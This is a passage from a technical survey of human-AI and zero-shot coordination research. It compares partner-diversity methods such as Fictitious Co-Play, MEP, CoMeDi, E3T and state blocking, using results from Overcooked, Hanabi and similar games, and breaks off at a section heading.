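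The researchers trained cooperators with four such programs and compared them with cooperators trained on other pools. One pool held four self-play agents, and the FCP pool held early, middle and late checkpoints of four self-play runs. Two other pools came from methods that deliberately make partners differ. One method is maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), which Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. The other is Sarkar and colleagues' CoMeDi.

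The test paired the language models with 16 hand-written partners they had never seen, four in each of four games. The games were the meeting game, Overcooked, a foraging game in which some food is too heavy for one agent, and a hunting game in which an agent can catch a rabbit alone but needs help to catch a stag.

| Training partners | Meeting | Foraging | Hunting | Overcooked | Best result with |
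|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PopGen* programs | 1.70 | 0.87 | 1.59 | 121 | 14 of 16 partners |
| Self-play agents | 1.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 63 | 0 |
| FCP | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 41 | 0 |
| MEP | 1.45 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 34 | 0 |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 86 | 2 |

The count of 14 includes two ties to two decimal places, one of them with FCP. The gap in foraging is small, and the Overcooked results varied so much between runs that the lead over CoMeDi there is uncertain. But FCP clearly did badly in Overcooked, scoring zero with two of the four partners.

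Fetching onions and putting them in pots made up about 80% of the task steps completed by the 20 self-play agents in the FCP agent's training pool. None of them ever served a soup, but they could still earn points because the game gave partial rewards for each step. A cooperator trained with such partners learns to do the rest of the job. When a scripted partner loaded and started the pot, the FCP agent delivered about three soups per game. When the partner only fetched dishes and served, the FCP agent never put an onion in a pot, so the pair made no soup.

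*PopGen* describes this as self-play collapsing into a few conventions. Insufficient training would explain it at least as well. The cooperators trained for 4 million steps in Overcooked, compared with a billion in the original FCP experiments, and their kitchen was a large one outside the standard five. An agent that has never served a soup hasn't learned the whole task, let alone settled on one of several good ways to share it. Strouse and colleagues' pool contained 32 fully trained cooks and this one contained none, so it's hard to say how much of FCP's failure came from having too few seeds.

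The test may also have suited *PopGen*'s partners. Many of the hand-written partners stick to one simple job or rule, which a language model can easily describe and program. People might be less predictable, and *PopGen* did not test its agents with them.

Another of its experiments gives cleaner evidence that variety matters. The researchers kept the training budget and the pool of eight partners the same size, but changed how many of the eight were distinct. With one or two distinct behaviours, every cooperator scored around zero with at least one scripted partner. With three or more, the average score with the most difficult partner rose to as much as 39. Average performance across all partners improved little after four. Because pool size and training budget were fixed, the improvement must have come from which behaviours the pool contained.

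### Rewarding partners for acting differently

Later methods rely less on chance to make partners different. Some give partners hidden preferences or vary the kitchens, and others add a term to the partners' training objective that rewards them for differing from one another.

Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) took the latter route in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*. A trajectory τ is the complete sequence of situations and actions in one game. Let πᵢ(τ) be the product of the probabilities that agent i assigns to the actions in that sequence, and let π̄(τ) be the average of this product over all n agents. In its simplest form, the added term is a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

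JSD = (1/n) × Σᵢ E[ log( πᵢ(τ) / π̄(τ) ) ], where each τ comes from a game that agent i plays with its own copy

If all the agents are identical, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. If no two agents ever produce the same trajectory, π̄(τ) is πᵢ(τ)/n, and the divergence reaches its maximum of log n.

Agents can reach that maximum without differing in any way that matters. Suppose two cooks follow the same plan for 400 steps, except that on step 10 one always stands still and the other always turns around. They never produce the same trajectory, so they score log 2, as much as two cooks who divide the work in completely different ways. Cui and colleagues give the example of a walking robot that learns to wiggle a finger at some point instead of learning a new way to walk.

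Lupu and colleagues anticipated this problem. Their full measure looks at each moment t in turn and gives less weight to actions further away in time:

δᵢ,ₜ(τ) = the product over all steps t′ of πᵢ(aₜ′ | sₜ′) raised to the power g^|t − t′|

Here πᵢ(aₜ′ | sₜ′) is the probability that agent i takes action a in situation s at step t′, and g is a number between 0 and 1. The researchers replace π(τ) with δ inside the logarithm and average over all steps. At g = 1, this gives the original divergence. At g = 0, only the action at the current step counts, so one odd move in a long game hardly affects the total. This reduces the finger-wiggling problem, but agents can still score highly by making many small changes that don't affect their partner.

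The method worked well in Hanabi. According to figures from Lupu and colleagues, agents trained with other-play averaged 24.24 with their own partners and 23.65 in cross-play. A best response to a pool of these agents scored 23.66 in cross-play, no real improvement, but adding trajectory diversity raised the score to 24.09.

The poor middle result for a pool without a diversity term may not carry over to FCP, whose pool differed in two important ways. First, other-play had already removed many of the arbitrary conventions from the agents in the tested pool. Second, the best response learned at the same time as its partners, and the objective rewarded them for scoring well with it. This pulled them towards compatible ways of playing, whereas FCP's partners were frozen.

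Sarkar and colleagues tested a simpler measure of this kind, which compares the agents' action probabilities in each situation. In Blind Bandits with three moves per player, using it almost always produced two agents that both played for S. Four of the six moves don't affect whether the players earn S, so 16 different sequences earn S and only one earns G. Two agents can differ in all four of those moves and still follow the same convention.

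MEP instead uses entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the available actions. It is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Zhao and colleagues average the action probabilities of all n agents in a situation s and add the entropy H of this average to the reward, with a weight α:

π̄(a | s) = (1/n) × Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s)

bonus = α × H(π̄(· | s))

In training, an agent gets an extra reward of −α log π̄(a | s) for each action, so it earns more for actions that the pool as a whole rarely takes. The computation this requires grows only in proportion to the number of agents, whereas comparing every agent with every other would take about a thousand comparisons for a pool of 32.

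The drawback becomes clear when the entropy is split into two parts, as *PopGen* does:

H(π̄) = average entropy of the individual agents + JSD(π₁, …, πₙ)

The first part measures how randomly each agent behaves, and the second measures how much the agents disagree. The bonus rewards both equally. In the corridor, one agent that always keeps right and another that always keeps left have an average policy of 50–50, with an entropy of log 2. Two agents that each choose a side by coin toss at every meeting have the same average policy and entropy, but they give a cooperator no conventions to learn, while the first pair gives it two.

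Random choices in the corridor cause collisions, so the task reward discourages them. It discourages randomness less where an action has little effect on the score or the entropy bonus is large. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, Zhao and colleagues measured a population entropy of 0.988 without the bonus and 1.791 at the two highest weights they tried. With six possible actions, the highest possible entropy is log 6, or about 1.792, so the pool's average behaviour at those weights was almost indistinguishable from choosing actions at random. Five agents that each always chose a single action could reach only log 5, or about 1.61, so some of the entropy must have come from randomness within the agents. Zhao and colleagues also describe agents in a pool trained with the bonus as less predictable, including one that threw an onion into a random spot.

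Random behaviour in a partner may have some use, since it takes the cooperator into unusual situations. In all five kitchens, an MEP agent trained with checkpoints from five runs scored higher with the human proxy than an FCP agent trained with checkpoints from ten. Zhao and colleagues found that FCP improved when they increased its runs from five to ten, but they did not try 32. MEP also gave its agent more practice with difficult partners, and the agent did worse when either that practice or the entropy bonus was removed. The comparison therefore supports MEP as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the entropy bonus helped by producing new conventions or by adding noise.

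### Penalising partners for being compatible

CoMeDi looks for agents that do well when paired with themselves but badly when paired with agents already in the pool. It uses this test instead of comparing actions because, Sarkar and colleagues reason, differences between two agents don't matter for the task if the agents can swap partners without losing reward.

This follows from a sensible definition of a good pool. Let D be the pool, and let S(D) be the average score that future partners would get if each could play with whichever member of D suited them best. Adding a new policy πₙ to the pool improves S(D) by at least

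p(πₙ) × [ J(πₙ, πₙ) − J(πₙ, π*) ]

Here π* is the existing member that works best with πₙ, and p(πₙ) is the probability that a future partner will play like πₙ. A new policy is worth adding if real partners might follow it and nobody in the pool already works well with it. But p is unknown, so the basic version of the method leaves it out and trains each new agent to maximise

J(πₙ, πₙ) − α × J(πₙ, π*)

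The first agent is trained by ordinary self-play, and each later one must differ from those before it. In Blind Bandits, this works where different seeds and action-based measures failed. The first agent learns to play for S. With α = 1, a second agent that also plays for S earns S − S = 0, while one that plays for G earns G − 0 = G. In ten repetitions, the second agent consistently learned to play for G.

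In games where agents can see each other, however, they can learn to cheat. In an example from Overcooked that Sarkar and colleagues give, one cook begins by putting a plate in a strange place. If its partner is a copy, the partner picks up the plate and both cook as usual. If the plate stays where it is, which signals a different partner, the first cook sabotages the game, for instance by doing nothing. Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a handshake. It barely lowers the self-play score but reduces the cross-play score to nearly zero, although the underlying cooking strategy may be unchanged. In the formula for S(D), p is close to zero for such an agent, because no person would behave this way.

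Cui and colleagues found the same behaviour in Hanabi, where agents trained to score badly with others deliberately played unplayable cards. Their remedy relies on the game's hidden information, so it doesn't carry over to a kitchen that both players can see in full.

Sarkar and colleagues prevent sabotage with what they call mixed play. Each mixed-play game works as follows:

1. Pick a random moment in the game.
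2. Until that moment, choose each player's action at every step from either the new policy or π*, at random. Ignore any rewards.
3. From that moment on, let the new policy control both players, and count the rewards.

A new agent may therefore find that a handshake has failed and still have to earn points with its own copy for the rest of the game. It can no longer infer from a misplaced plate that its partner is a stranger, so sabotage becomes expensive. The full objective adds the mixed-play reward J_M with a weight β:

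J(πₙ, πₙ) − α × J(πₙ, π*) + β × J_M(πₙ, π*)

Some invented scores, assuming α = 0.5 and β = 1, illustrate the effect. Even an honest agent scores less than half as much in mixed play as in self-play, because on average only half of the game counts.

| New agent | With itself | With π* | Mixed play | Objective without mixed play | Full objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats an old convention | 200 | 200 | 95 | 100 | 195 |
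| Repeats it but adds a handshake and sabotage | 180 | 0 | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Follows a new convention | 200 | 60 | 90 | 170 | 260 |

Without mixed play, the saboteur beats the agent with a new convention. With mixed play, the new convention wins easily.

The weight β still has to be chosen carefully. Sarkar and colleagues tested it in a two-step game called Balance Beam, in which two players on a line of five positions try to land on the same spot. They must move at every step, and stepping off the line brings a large penalty. A perfect score is 2. Without mixed play, the second agent averaged 1.62 when paired with itself, and a player stepped off the line in 16% of its cross-play games with the first agent. At β = 0.5, it scored a perfect 2 with itself and nobody stepped off. At β = 1, 24% of the cross-play games were perfect, so the second agent had partly gone back to the first agent's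 convention.

In both the foraging and hunting games in *PopGen*, CoMeDi's cooperators did worse on average than those trained with plain self-play pools, which suggests that incompatible partners are not always the most useful. The pool may not be the only reason, because CoMeDi's cooperator also trains differently. It practises with a copy of itself and learns to imitate the pool's conventions, whereas the FCP cooperator learns a best response by playing with the pool.

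### Why a high diversity score can mislead

Low cross-play scores seem a more meaningful sign of variety than different actions, but they can mislead even when no agent is exploiting the measure. Cui and colleagues point out that two agents may also do badly together because both are brittle and fail at the slightest departure from what they are used to. The poor state coverage that Gessler and colleagues described would make agents brittle in this way. A pool of brittle agents that all follow one convention could therefore look varied.

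Other measures have similar loopholes. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023), which studies a simulated robot that tidies a home with a partner, found that earlier methods did not produce varied ways of working together in this task. Its own method uses a discriminator, a network that learns to tell behaviours apart, and rewards partners for being easy to distinguish. This raised the success rate by 35% over the earlier methods. In principle, though, partners could earn this reward through distinctive but irrelevant habits, just as they could score well on trajectory diversity.

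*PopGen* measures the descriptions of its partners instead of their behaviour. A language model converts each description into a list of numbers of unit length, eₖ, and the diversity of the pool is the average distance between pairs:

D = average over all pairs k, ℓ of √( 2 × (1 − eₖ · eₗ) )

This ignores trivial differences in movement, but a set of nonsensical descriptions could score very well, so *PopGen* also has a language model grade the descriptions for realism, relevance and detail. Even then, the programs behaved as described in only 66% of games when the researchers tried them from new starting positions.

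Diversity scores are poor predictors of success. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tried several diversity measures in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, and none predicted performance well. They used search algorithms designed to find many different behaviours and obtained the most behaviourally diverse pool of any they compared in Overcooked, but agents trained with it coordinated worse with new partners. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) replaced a measure based on single actions with one based on trajectories, and the results barely changed.

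All of these measures describe how the members of a pool differ from one another. The cooperator, however, needs some of them to resemble the partners it will eventually meet. S(D) captures this, but calculating it requires those partners or good models of them, and FCP trains with neither.

Sarkar and colleagues made a rare comparison between the conventions that training produces and those that people use. They built a pool of eight conventions for the ring kitchen, trained a cooperator with it and had 25 people play with the cooperator. A classifier then estimated which of the eight conventions best matched each situation. It found a clear match in 2,349 of 5,000 situations. Half of these matched the first convention, which ordinary self-play had found, and a quarter matched the third. Three of the eight hardly ever came up. The first convention was the most common for 20 of the 25 people,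 but nobody followed a single convention throughout.

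## What past checkpoints supply: weaker partners and unfamiliar situations

Separate training runs give an FCP cooperator partners that share the work in different ways, but by the end of training all of those partners can cook. Past checkpoints add partners that can't cook at all or that cook about half as much as the fully trained ones. When Strouse and colleagues left the past checkpoints out, FCP's scores fell more than with any other change they made to it.

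### The pool without its past checkpoints

For this test, the researchers trained cooperators with only the 32 fully trained agents as partners. They also tried varying the partners' networks. Half of the partners had a memory and half did not, and each half included both wide (256 units) and narrow (16 units) decision networks. All the cooperators then played 540-step games with held-out partners. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game across the five kitchens.

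| Test partner | Full pool | No past checkpoints | Full pool, varied networks | No past checkpoints, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without past checkpoints, the cooperator delivered less than half as much with the human proxy and almost nothing with an untrained partner. Giving the partners varied networks recovered 29% to 40% of the loss, but added nothing when the pool already contained past checkpoints. Some of that recovery may come from differences in the partners' skill, since an agent with a narrow network or no memory probably cooks less well. A trial with people also favoured the full pool.

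The 60 "varied" self-play agents came from five seeds, four network designs and three stages of training, so 20 were untrained and another 20 were half-trained. A cooperator that had practised with similarly weak partners was bound to have an advantage. If all 20 untrained agents played like the five in the bottom row, then with the other 40, the cooperator trained with the full pool scored about 12.5 soups and the one trained without past checkpoints scored about 9.9. So the checkpoints also helped with partners that could cook, but the untrained partners account for nearly 60% of the difference in the middle row.

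Removing the checkpoints also cut the pool from 96 policies to 32, which might have lowered the scores by itself. This is unlikely, since the kind of partner evidently mattered more than the number. In the experiment with different numbers of training runs, a cooperator trained with only 12 partners, three checkpoints from each of four runs, delivered 8.4 soups with the human proxy, compared with 4.7 for the cooperator trained with 32 experts.

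The ablation can't show which of the weaker checkpoints did the work, because Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained ones together.

### Learning to help or meeting more situations

One plausible reason weak partners make good training is that they teach the cooperator to help. An agent that plays with novices learns to notice what isn't getting done and do it, while one that always has an expert partner can do its half of the job and wait for the rest. Strouse and colleagues describe the checkpoints as a way to simulate different levels of skill.

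The other possible reason is state coverage. A weak partner leaves plates on the wrong counters and soup on the stove, and it blocks doorways. The cooperator therefore practises in situations that two experts would never create, and it no longer fails when a new partner creates one. If this explanation is right, anything else that produced the same situations would work as well as a weak partner.

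The idea of training helpers with partially trained partners is slightly older than FCP. In *Learning Robust Helpful Behaviors in Two-Player Cooperative Atari Environments*, Tylkin, Radanovic and Parkes (2021) used a version of the arcade game *Space Invaders* in which two players try to maximise a joint score. They trained a network to control both players and froze copies of a single player at four points during training, from novice to expert. They then trained a helper as a best response to one of the frozen players.

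| Partner | With its own copy | With the expert | With a helper trained for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 878 | 694 | 1,701 |
| Medium | 1,134 | 963 | 2,434 |
| Skilled | 2,141 | 1,826 | 3,844 |

All three did worse with the expert than with another player at their own level. Ten people who played the game showed the same pattern, averaging 704 points with the medium agent, 545 with the expert and 1,547 with the helper trained for the medium agent. Extra practice doesn't explain the helpers' success, because one helper that trained for only as many episodes as its medium partner still scored 2,148 with that partner.

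Strouse and colleagues describe FCP as an extension of this work to several skill levels and random seeds. The *Space Invaders* results show that playing well and being a good partner are different abilities, but they fit both explanations: the helper may have learned what a weaker player needs, or the expert may have failed because it had never seen the screen states that a weaker player leaves.

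### A game with no conventions to clash

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to expose an agent to unusual situations without weak partners. Gessler and colleagues tried this, starting with a game so simple that poor state coverage is the only possible cause of failure.

In their button game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. Bob then sees one of 2N light bulbs come on and has to guess the animal. The players earn 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. The number of the bulb is

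bulb = 2 × button + pet, where pet is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog

An even bulb therefore means a cat and an odd one means a dog, whichever button Alice presses, so she and Bob don't need to agree on what the bulbs mean.

Self-play agents nevertheless failed with partners from other runs. Suppose there are five buttons, numbered 0 to 4, and one Alice always presses button 3. Her Bob sees only bulbs 6 and 7, so he learns the right answer for those two and gets no practice with the other eight. When he is paired with an Alice who prefers button 1, he sees bulb 2 or 3 and has to guess.

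Anyone who looked only at the cross-play scores would have blamed clashing conventions, although the game has none. Another Bob, trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, scored perfectly with every Alice. That random Alice is close to FCP's untrained checkpoint, but in this game she is just as useful as a trained one, so Bob learned nothing about helping a weak partner.

### Self-play from unusual starting positions

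Gessler and colleagues then took the same idea to the five standard kitchens. Their procedure trains ten agents as follows:

1. Pair every agent with every other and record some games.
2. Save the situation at every tenth step: where the cooks are, what they are holding, and what is in the pots and on the counters.
3. Train each agent with its own copy, but start every game from a randomly chosen saved situation.
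4. Repeat this ten times over the course of training, while keeping the total amount of practice the same as in ordinary self-play.

No agent trains with a different agent or with a deliberately weak one. The gap between self-play and cross-play shrank in three of the five kitchens. The other two, Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, had almost no gap to begin with.

| Kitchen | Gap, ordinary self-play | Gap, varied starts | Cross-play, ordinary self-play | Cross-play, varied starts |
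|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 | 59 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 | 96 | 198 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty in these kitchens comes from poor state coverage and that Overcooked is therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination. That is hard to dispute for Forced Coordination, where 87% of the gap disappeared. The agents in this experiment also had no memory, so they could not have learned to judge a partner by its earlier behaviour.

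The results in the ring, where both cooks must go round the same way, are more ambiguous. A gap of 71 points, or about three and a half soups, remains between self-play and cross-play. But self-play scores also rose, from 214 to 269, because some agents found faster ways of working and scored about 300. Varied starts removed only 40% of the gap, yet they raised cross-play to 198, close to what the original agents had scored with their own copies. I think both conventions and coverage matter in the ring, but the scores don't cleanly separate their effects.

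The design also gave the agents information about their test partners during training. The saved situations came from games among the same ten agents that the researchers later tested with one another, so each agent had practised in the kinds of situation its test partners create. Those situations could even contain traces of a convention, for instance when both cooks are halfway round the ring and facing clockwise. An FCP agent gets no such information about its test partners. The benefit of varied starts might well be smaller with people or with agents from outside the group.

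### Partners who keep failing

The largest drop in the FCP ablation, from 8.6 soups to 1.0, is with untrained partners, and the varied-start experiment does little to explain it. Gessler and colleagues tested their agents only with one another, and all of them could cook. In training, each agent's partner was a competent copy of itself that would soon help it recover from even a strange starting position, so the agent never had to make soup beside a partner who contributed nothing for a whole game.

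*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea of unit tests from software engineering, testing agents in short scenes where the right behaviour is obvious. In some scenes, such as a kitchen with a finished soup left on a counter, the agent should do the same thing whoever its partner is. In others, the right action depends on the partner. If the partner has stopped moving altogether, perhaps because the person has left the keyboard, the agent should take over the partner's jobs. To recognise this, the agent needs to remember the last few moments, because in a still picture an idle cook looks the same as one who is about to move.

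None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of the tests. Training from a wider range of situations, such as those found in recordings of people, improved the test results but lowered the average reward in ordinary games. This drop in reward did not occur in the varied-start experiment.

A hand-designed planning program did much better. It passed 86% of the scenes that depended only on the situation and 95% of those that depended on the partner's behaviour at that moment. It also passed 75% of the scenes designed to require memory, even though it had almost none. A cook who always does the most useful remaining job will cover for an idle partner without working out that the partner is idle. Some of what looks like learning to help weak partners may therefore be general competence, which an agent could gain from training in a wide range of situations.

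There is some evidence that skill matters separately. Zhang and colleagues varied both the kitchens and the partners, and found that the cooperator's internal representation captured the partner's broad skill level but not its specific intended actions. This fits the idea that the cooperator learns something about weak partners as such, though a network can represent a fact without using it. In *PECAN*, Lou, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to sort partners into low, medium and high skill from their past play, and gave the result to the cooperator. Scores with the human proxy fell when they removed the classifier.

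State coverage probably explains much of how the checkpoints help a cooperator work with competent partners. It is a less convincing explanation for partners who keep failing, with whom the ablation found the largest effect. A more direct test would pair agents trained from varied starts with untrained cooks and check whether the pairs serve any soup.

### Kitchens in which only one cook knows the recipe

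In the standard kitchens, both cooks can see everything that matters and there is only one dish. Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that each cook sees only two squares in every direction and there are two possible recipes. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. In the paper's six specially designed kitchens, only one cook can see which recipe is wanted, and the other has to find out.

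The uninformed cook can learn the recipe in three ways, with two kitchens for each. In the "grounded coordination" kitchens, the informed cook can press a button that shows its partner the recipe, for a small point penalty. The "test-time protocol" kitchens have no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct and can work out a code from that. In the "demo cook" kitchens, the informed cook can only start cooking and let its partner see which ingredient it chose.

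Self-play agents developed private codes, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, that worked well with their training partners but badly with other agents. The table shows average cross-play scores for agents trained by four methods, including other-play, which here swaps the ingredients at random during training.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-play | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
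| Grounded coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-time protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-time protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Scores varied widely between pairs, so small differences mean little. Varied starts helped when the informed cook could demonstrate the recipe, most clearly in the simple demo kitchen. In the other four kitchens, agents trained with them lost points on average. Practice in many situations doesn't teach an agent what a stranger means by putting an onion on the middle counter.

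FCP had the best cross-play score in the four kitchens without demonstrations, but its highest score was only 46 points, little more than the value of two soups. It came last in both kitchens with demonstrations. Gessler and colleagues suggest that their pool of three checkpoints from each of eight runs was too small. They also note that FCP agents did poorly even with copies of themselves, which are also unfamiliar partners.

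Weak partners may have made things worse here. When an informed partner gives no usable hint, the other cook has to guess between two equally likely recipes. A right guess gains 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so guessing gains nothing on average. A cooperator that spends much of its training in this position may learn to stop delivering, or to ignore what its partner puts in the pot. In the original kitchens, a competent cook can usually make up for a bad one, but it can't make up for information that its partner fails to pass on.

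### Partners who sometimes act at random

If disorder is what weak partners contribute, there are cheaper ways to get it than training 32 agents and storing their past selves. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, trained a single agent with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random. The method is called E3T, and its partner follows the policy

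π_partner = ε × π_random + (1 − ε) × π_agent

Here π_random chooses each available action with equal probability, and ε is how often the partner uses it. At ε = 0.3, the partner acts randomly about three times in ten and otherwise does what the agent would do in its place. E3T adds a small network that predicts the partner's next action from its last five moves and passes the prediction to the agent.

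The random actions alone can make a big difference. In a three-player football exercise, self-play agents scored in 79% of attempts with the teammates they had trained with and in 7% with teammates from other runs. Agents trained with random actions mixed in, but without the prediction network, scored in 76% and 49% of attempts, respectively. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three training runs of each kind, but a rise from 7% to 49% without any weak checkpoints is good evidence for the state coverage explanation.

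In the cooking game, E3T averaged 114.1 points with a human proxy, against 71.7 for FCP and 65.8 for self-play. E3T took 1.9 hours to train for one kitchen, while FCP took 7.6. The comparison may overstate E3T's advantage, however. The FCP models, which Yang Li provided from outside the E3T team, barely beat self-play, whereas Strouse and colleagues found that FCP beat it by a large margin.

The best amount of randomness varied with the layout and the partner. In the ring, Yan and colleagues got the best results at ε = 0.5 with the human proxy and at ε = 0.3 with other trained agents. They suggest this is because the proxy often stands still and so requires less coordination. In Forced Coordination, the best value was zero. When a partner there keeps dropping or misplacing things, the cook at the pots gets too little practice at the rest of the job.

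Yan and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the random actions can cost when the partner turns out to be skilled. If π′ is the best response to the mixed partner, R is the largest possible reward in one step and V is the expected discounted total, then

V(π′, π_agent) ≥ V(π_agent, π_agent) − 4Rε / (1 − γ)²

This bound is reassuring in principle, but it is too loose to be useful at the settings people use. With the common discount factor γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.3, its last term is 12,000 × R, while the highest total anyone could earn is only 100 × R. The bound can be informative only when ε is below 0.0025, or one random action in 400, so the case for mixing in random actions has to rest on the experiments.

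### Partners who must avoid certain situations

Random actions produce a partner who is competent but keeps twitching. Kang and colleagues wanted partners with flaws that make more sense, such as a cook who always takes the long way round. In their method, state blocking, a partner loses points for getting close to a chosen situation and has to find another way to do the job. Its reward at each step is

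r̃ = r − α × Σ 1 / (distance from the blocked situation + a small constant)

The sum runs over all the situations blocked in that game, usually just one, and α sets the size of the penalty. Changing the blocked situation changes how the partner plays, so a single network that takes the blocked situations as input can act as many different partners. The agent the researchers want to train plays half its games with these partners and half with a copy of itself. It earns the ordinary reward and isn't told what its partner is avoiding.

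Blocking a partner from certain situations can leave it unable to do its job. For example, a cook that can't go near the plates can never serve anything. The method therefore estimates how much each block would lower the team's score and, over time, chooses the most damaging blocks less often.

Kang and colleagues compared the methods in one codebase. The scores below are for pairs of agents trained by the same method from different random seeds.

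| Kitchen | Self-play | FCP | E3T | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 38 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 98 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 165 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 105 | 160 |

FCP beats E3T in every row, the reverse of what Yan and colleagues reported. The test partners differed, since a human proxy is not much like a second E3T agent. Kang and colleagues also fixed ε at 0.3 everywhere, including in Forced Coordination, while tuning their own method's settings for each kitchen. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), E3T again beat a simple best response to a pool of partners. The ranking clearly depends a good deal on who runs the experiment and which partners they test with.

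The ablations of state blocking are more informative than the ranking of methods. In Counter Circuit, the full method scored 168 in cross-play. Choosing blocks evenly, without avoiding the most damaging ones, lowered the score to 119. Training only with blocked partners, and never with a copy of the agent itself, gave 69. Training without blocked partners gave 38, the same as E3T. This makes sense because state blocking takes random actions and action prediction from E3T, and little else is left without the blocked partners.

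So in this kitchen, random actions had very little effect, while coherent detours had a large one. A half-trained checkpoint is probably more like the detours, because it follows a plan, though a poor one, while an untrained checkpoint acts mostly at random. The drop from 168 to 119 also suggests that partners who can't do essential parts of the job are worse to train with, at least for an agent whose future partners are competent. In a trial with 40 people, state blocking scored highest in all five kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery.

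Kang and colleagues tested agents on one task that allows far more conventions than a kitchen does. Four agents start in the middle of a small grid and have to cover four goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. FCP agents scored 987 with copies of themselves but only 236 with FCP agents from other runs, while agents trained with state blocking scored 957 with agents from other runs. FCP's pool came from ten training runs. If the agents in each run learned only one division of the goals, the pool could cover at most ten of the 24, and adding earlier checkpoints from those runs would not reliably supply the others.

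### Which checkpoints to keep

Most researchers still follow the original method. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), for example, builds its FCP pool from initial, middle and final checkpoints of eight runs. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) instead discards every checkpoint whose average return is 20 or less and samples from the rest, reducing 50 candidates to 20 competent partners.

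It can be reasonable to include an untrained checkpoint or to leave it out, depending on whom the agent will meet. Training with one prepares the agent well for beginners, and the FCP ablation suggests that an agent without this preparation may be nearly helpless. But the untrained checkpoint also takes up a third of the agent's practice. The FCP agents that Kang and colleagues trained had no untrained partners, yet they did far better in cross-play than self-play agents, scoring 140 points against 10 in Forced Coordination. The untrained checkpoint may be unnecessary if the agent's future partners can already cook.

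A compromise is to keep every level and adjust how often the cooperator meets each one. Lou and colleagues sort the checkpoints into low, medium and high groups by stage of training and add a fourth group that contains only the cooperator's own copy. For each round of training they pick a group, then build a new partner by averaging the policies in it with random weights. Groups with which the cooperator scores badly come up more often:

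probability of group i ∝ (rank of group i)^β, where the group with the lowest score has the highest rank

With four groups and β = 1, the lowest-scoring group is chosen 40% of the time and the highest-scoring one 10%. But a low score may mean either that the cooperator is handling those partners badly, in which case more practice will help, or that it is doing as well as anyone could with partners who contribute nothing. Untrained cooks will nearly always score lowest, so this rule can keep pairing the cooperator with them long after it has learned all it can.

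The choice of the middle checkpoint is ambiguous in the same way. Strouse and colleagues keep the checkpoint that earns half the final reward when it plays with itself, but cooks with quite different weaknesses can earn that reward. One may do every job slowly and need a partner to share the work. Another may fill pots efficiently but seldom serve, so it needs a partner who does the serving. A third may know the whole routine but lose half its time bumping into the other cook, so it needs a partner who stays out of its way. Since each network learns all five kitchens, a "half-trained" agent might even be an expert in the small kitchens and useless in the large ones.

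In the *Space Invaders* experiment, for example, Tylkin and colleagues trained the ordinary medium agent, one that preferred to stay close to its partner, and one that preferred to keep its distance. The three scored almost the same when paired with copies of themselves, but their scores differed more when they were paired with helpers.

| Partner | With its own copy | Helper for the ordinary agent | Helper for the close agent | Helper for the distant agent |
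|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,134 | 2,434 | 1,836 | 2,197 |
| Close | 1,111 | 1,227 | 1,932 | 1,210 |
| Distant | 1,141 | 1,548 | 1,405 | 2,375 |

Each agent did best with the helper trained for it. The close agent gained 74% from its own helper and only about 10% from either of the others. The agent's stage of training mattered less. With the ordinary medium agent, the helper trained for it scored 2,434, while the helper trained for the novice scored 2,294 and the one trained for the skilled agent scored 2,204. Knowing a partner's habits was therefore more useful than knowing its skill level. This also suggests that a few runs that produce different habits would add more than many extra checkpoints from one run.

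A better measure of a partner is the score it can reach with the right teammate. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for testing agents with unfamiliar teammates, rates its test partners this way. It estimates the return of a best response to each partner, then pairs each partner with the best responses to the others to check whether they need different teammates. The close and distant agents' scores with their own copies differ by 3%, but the distant agent reaches 23% more with its own helper, so the two are not equal by this measure. However, training a separate best response for each of FCP's 96 partners would take 96 more training runs, about three times as many as the whole method needs now.

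## How the cooperator learns to read and follow its partner

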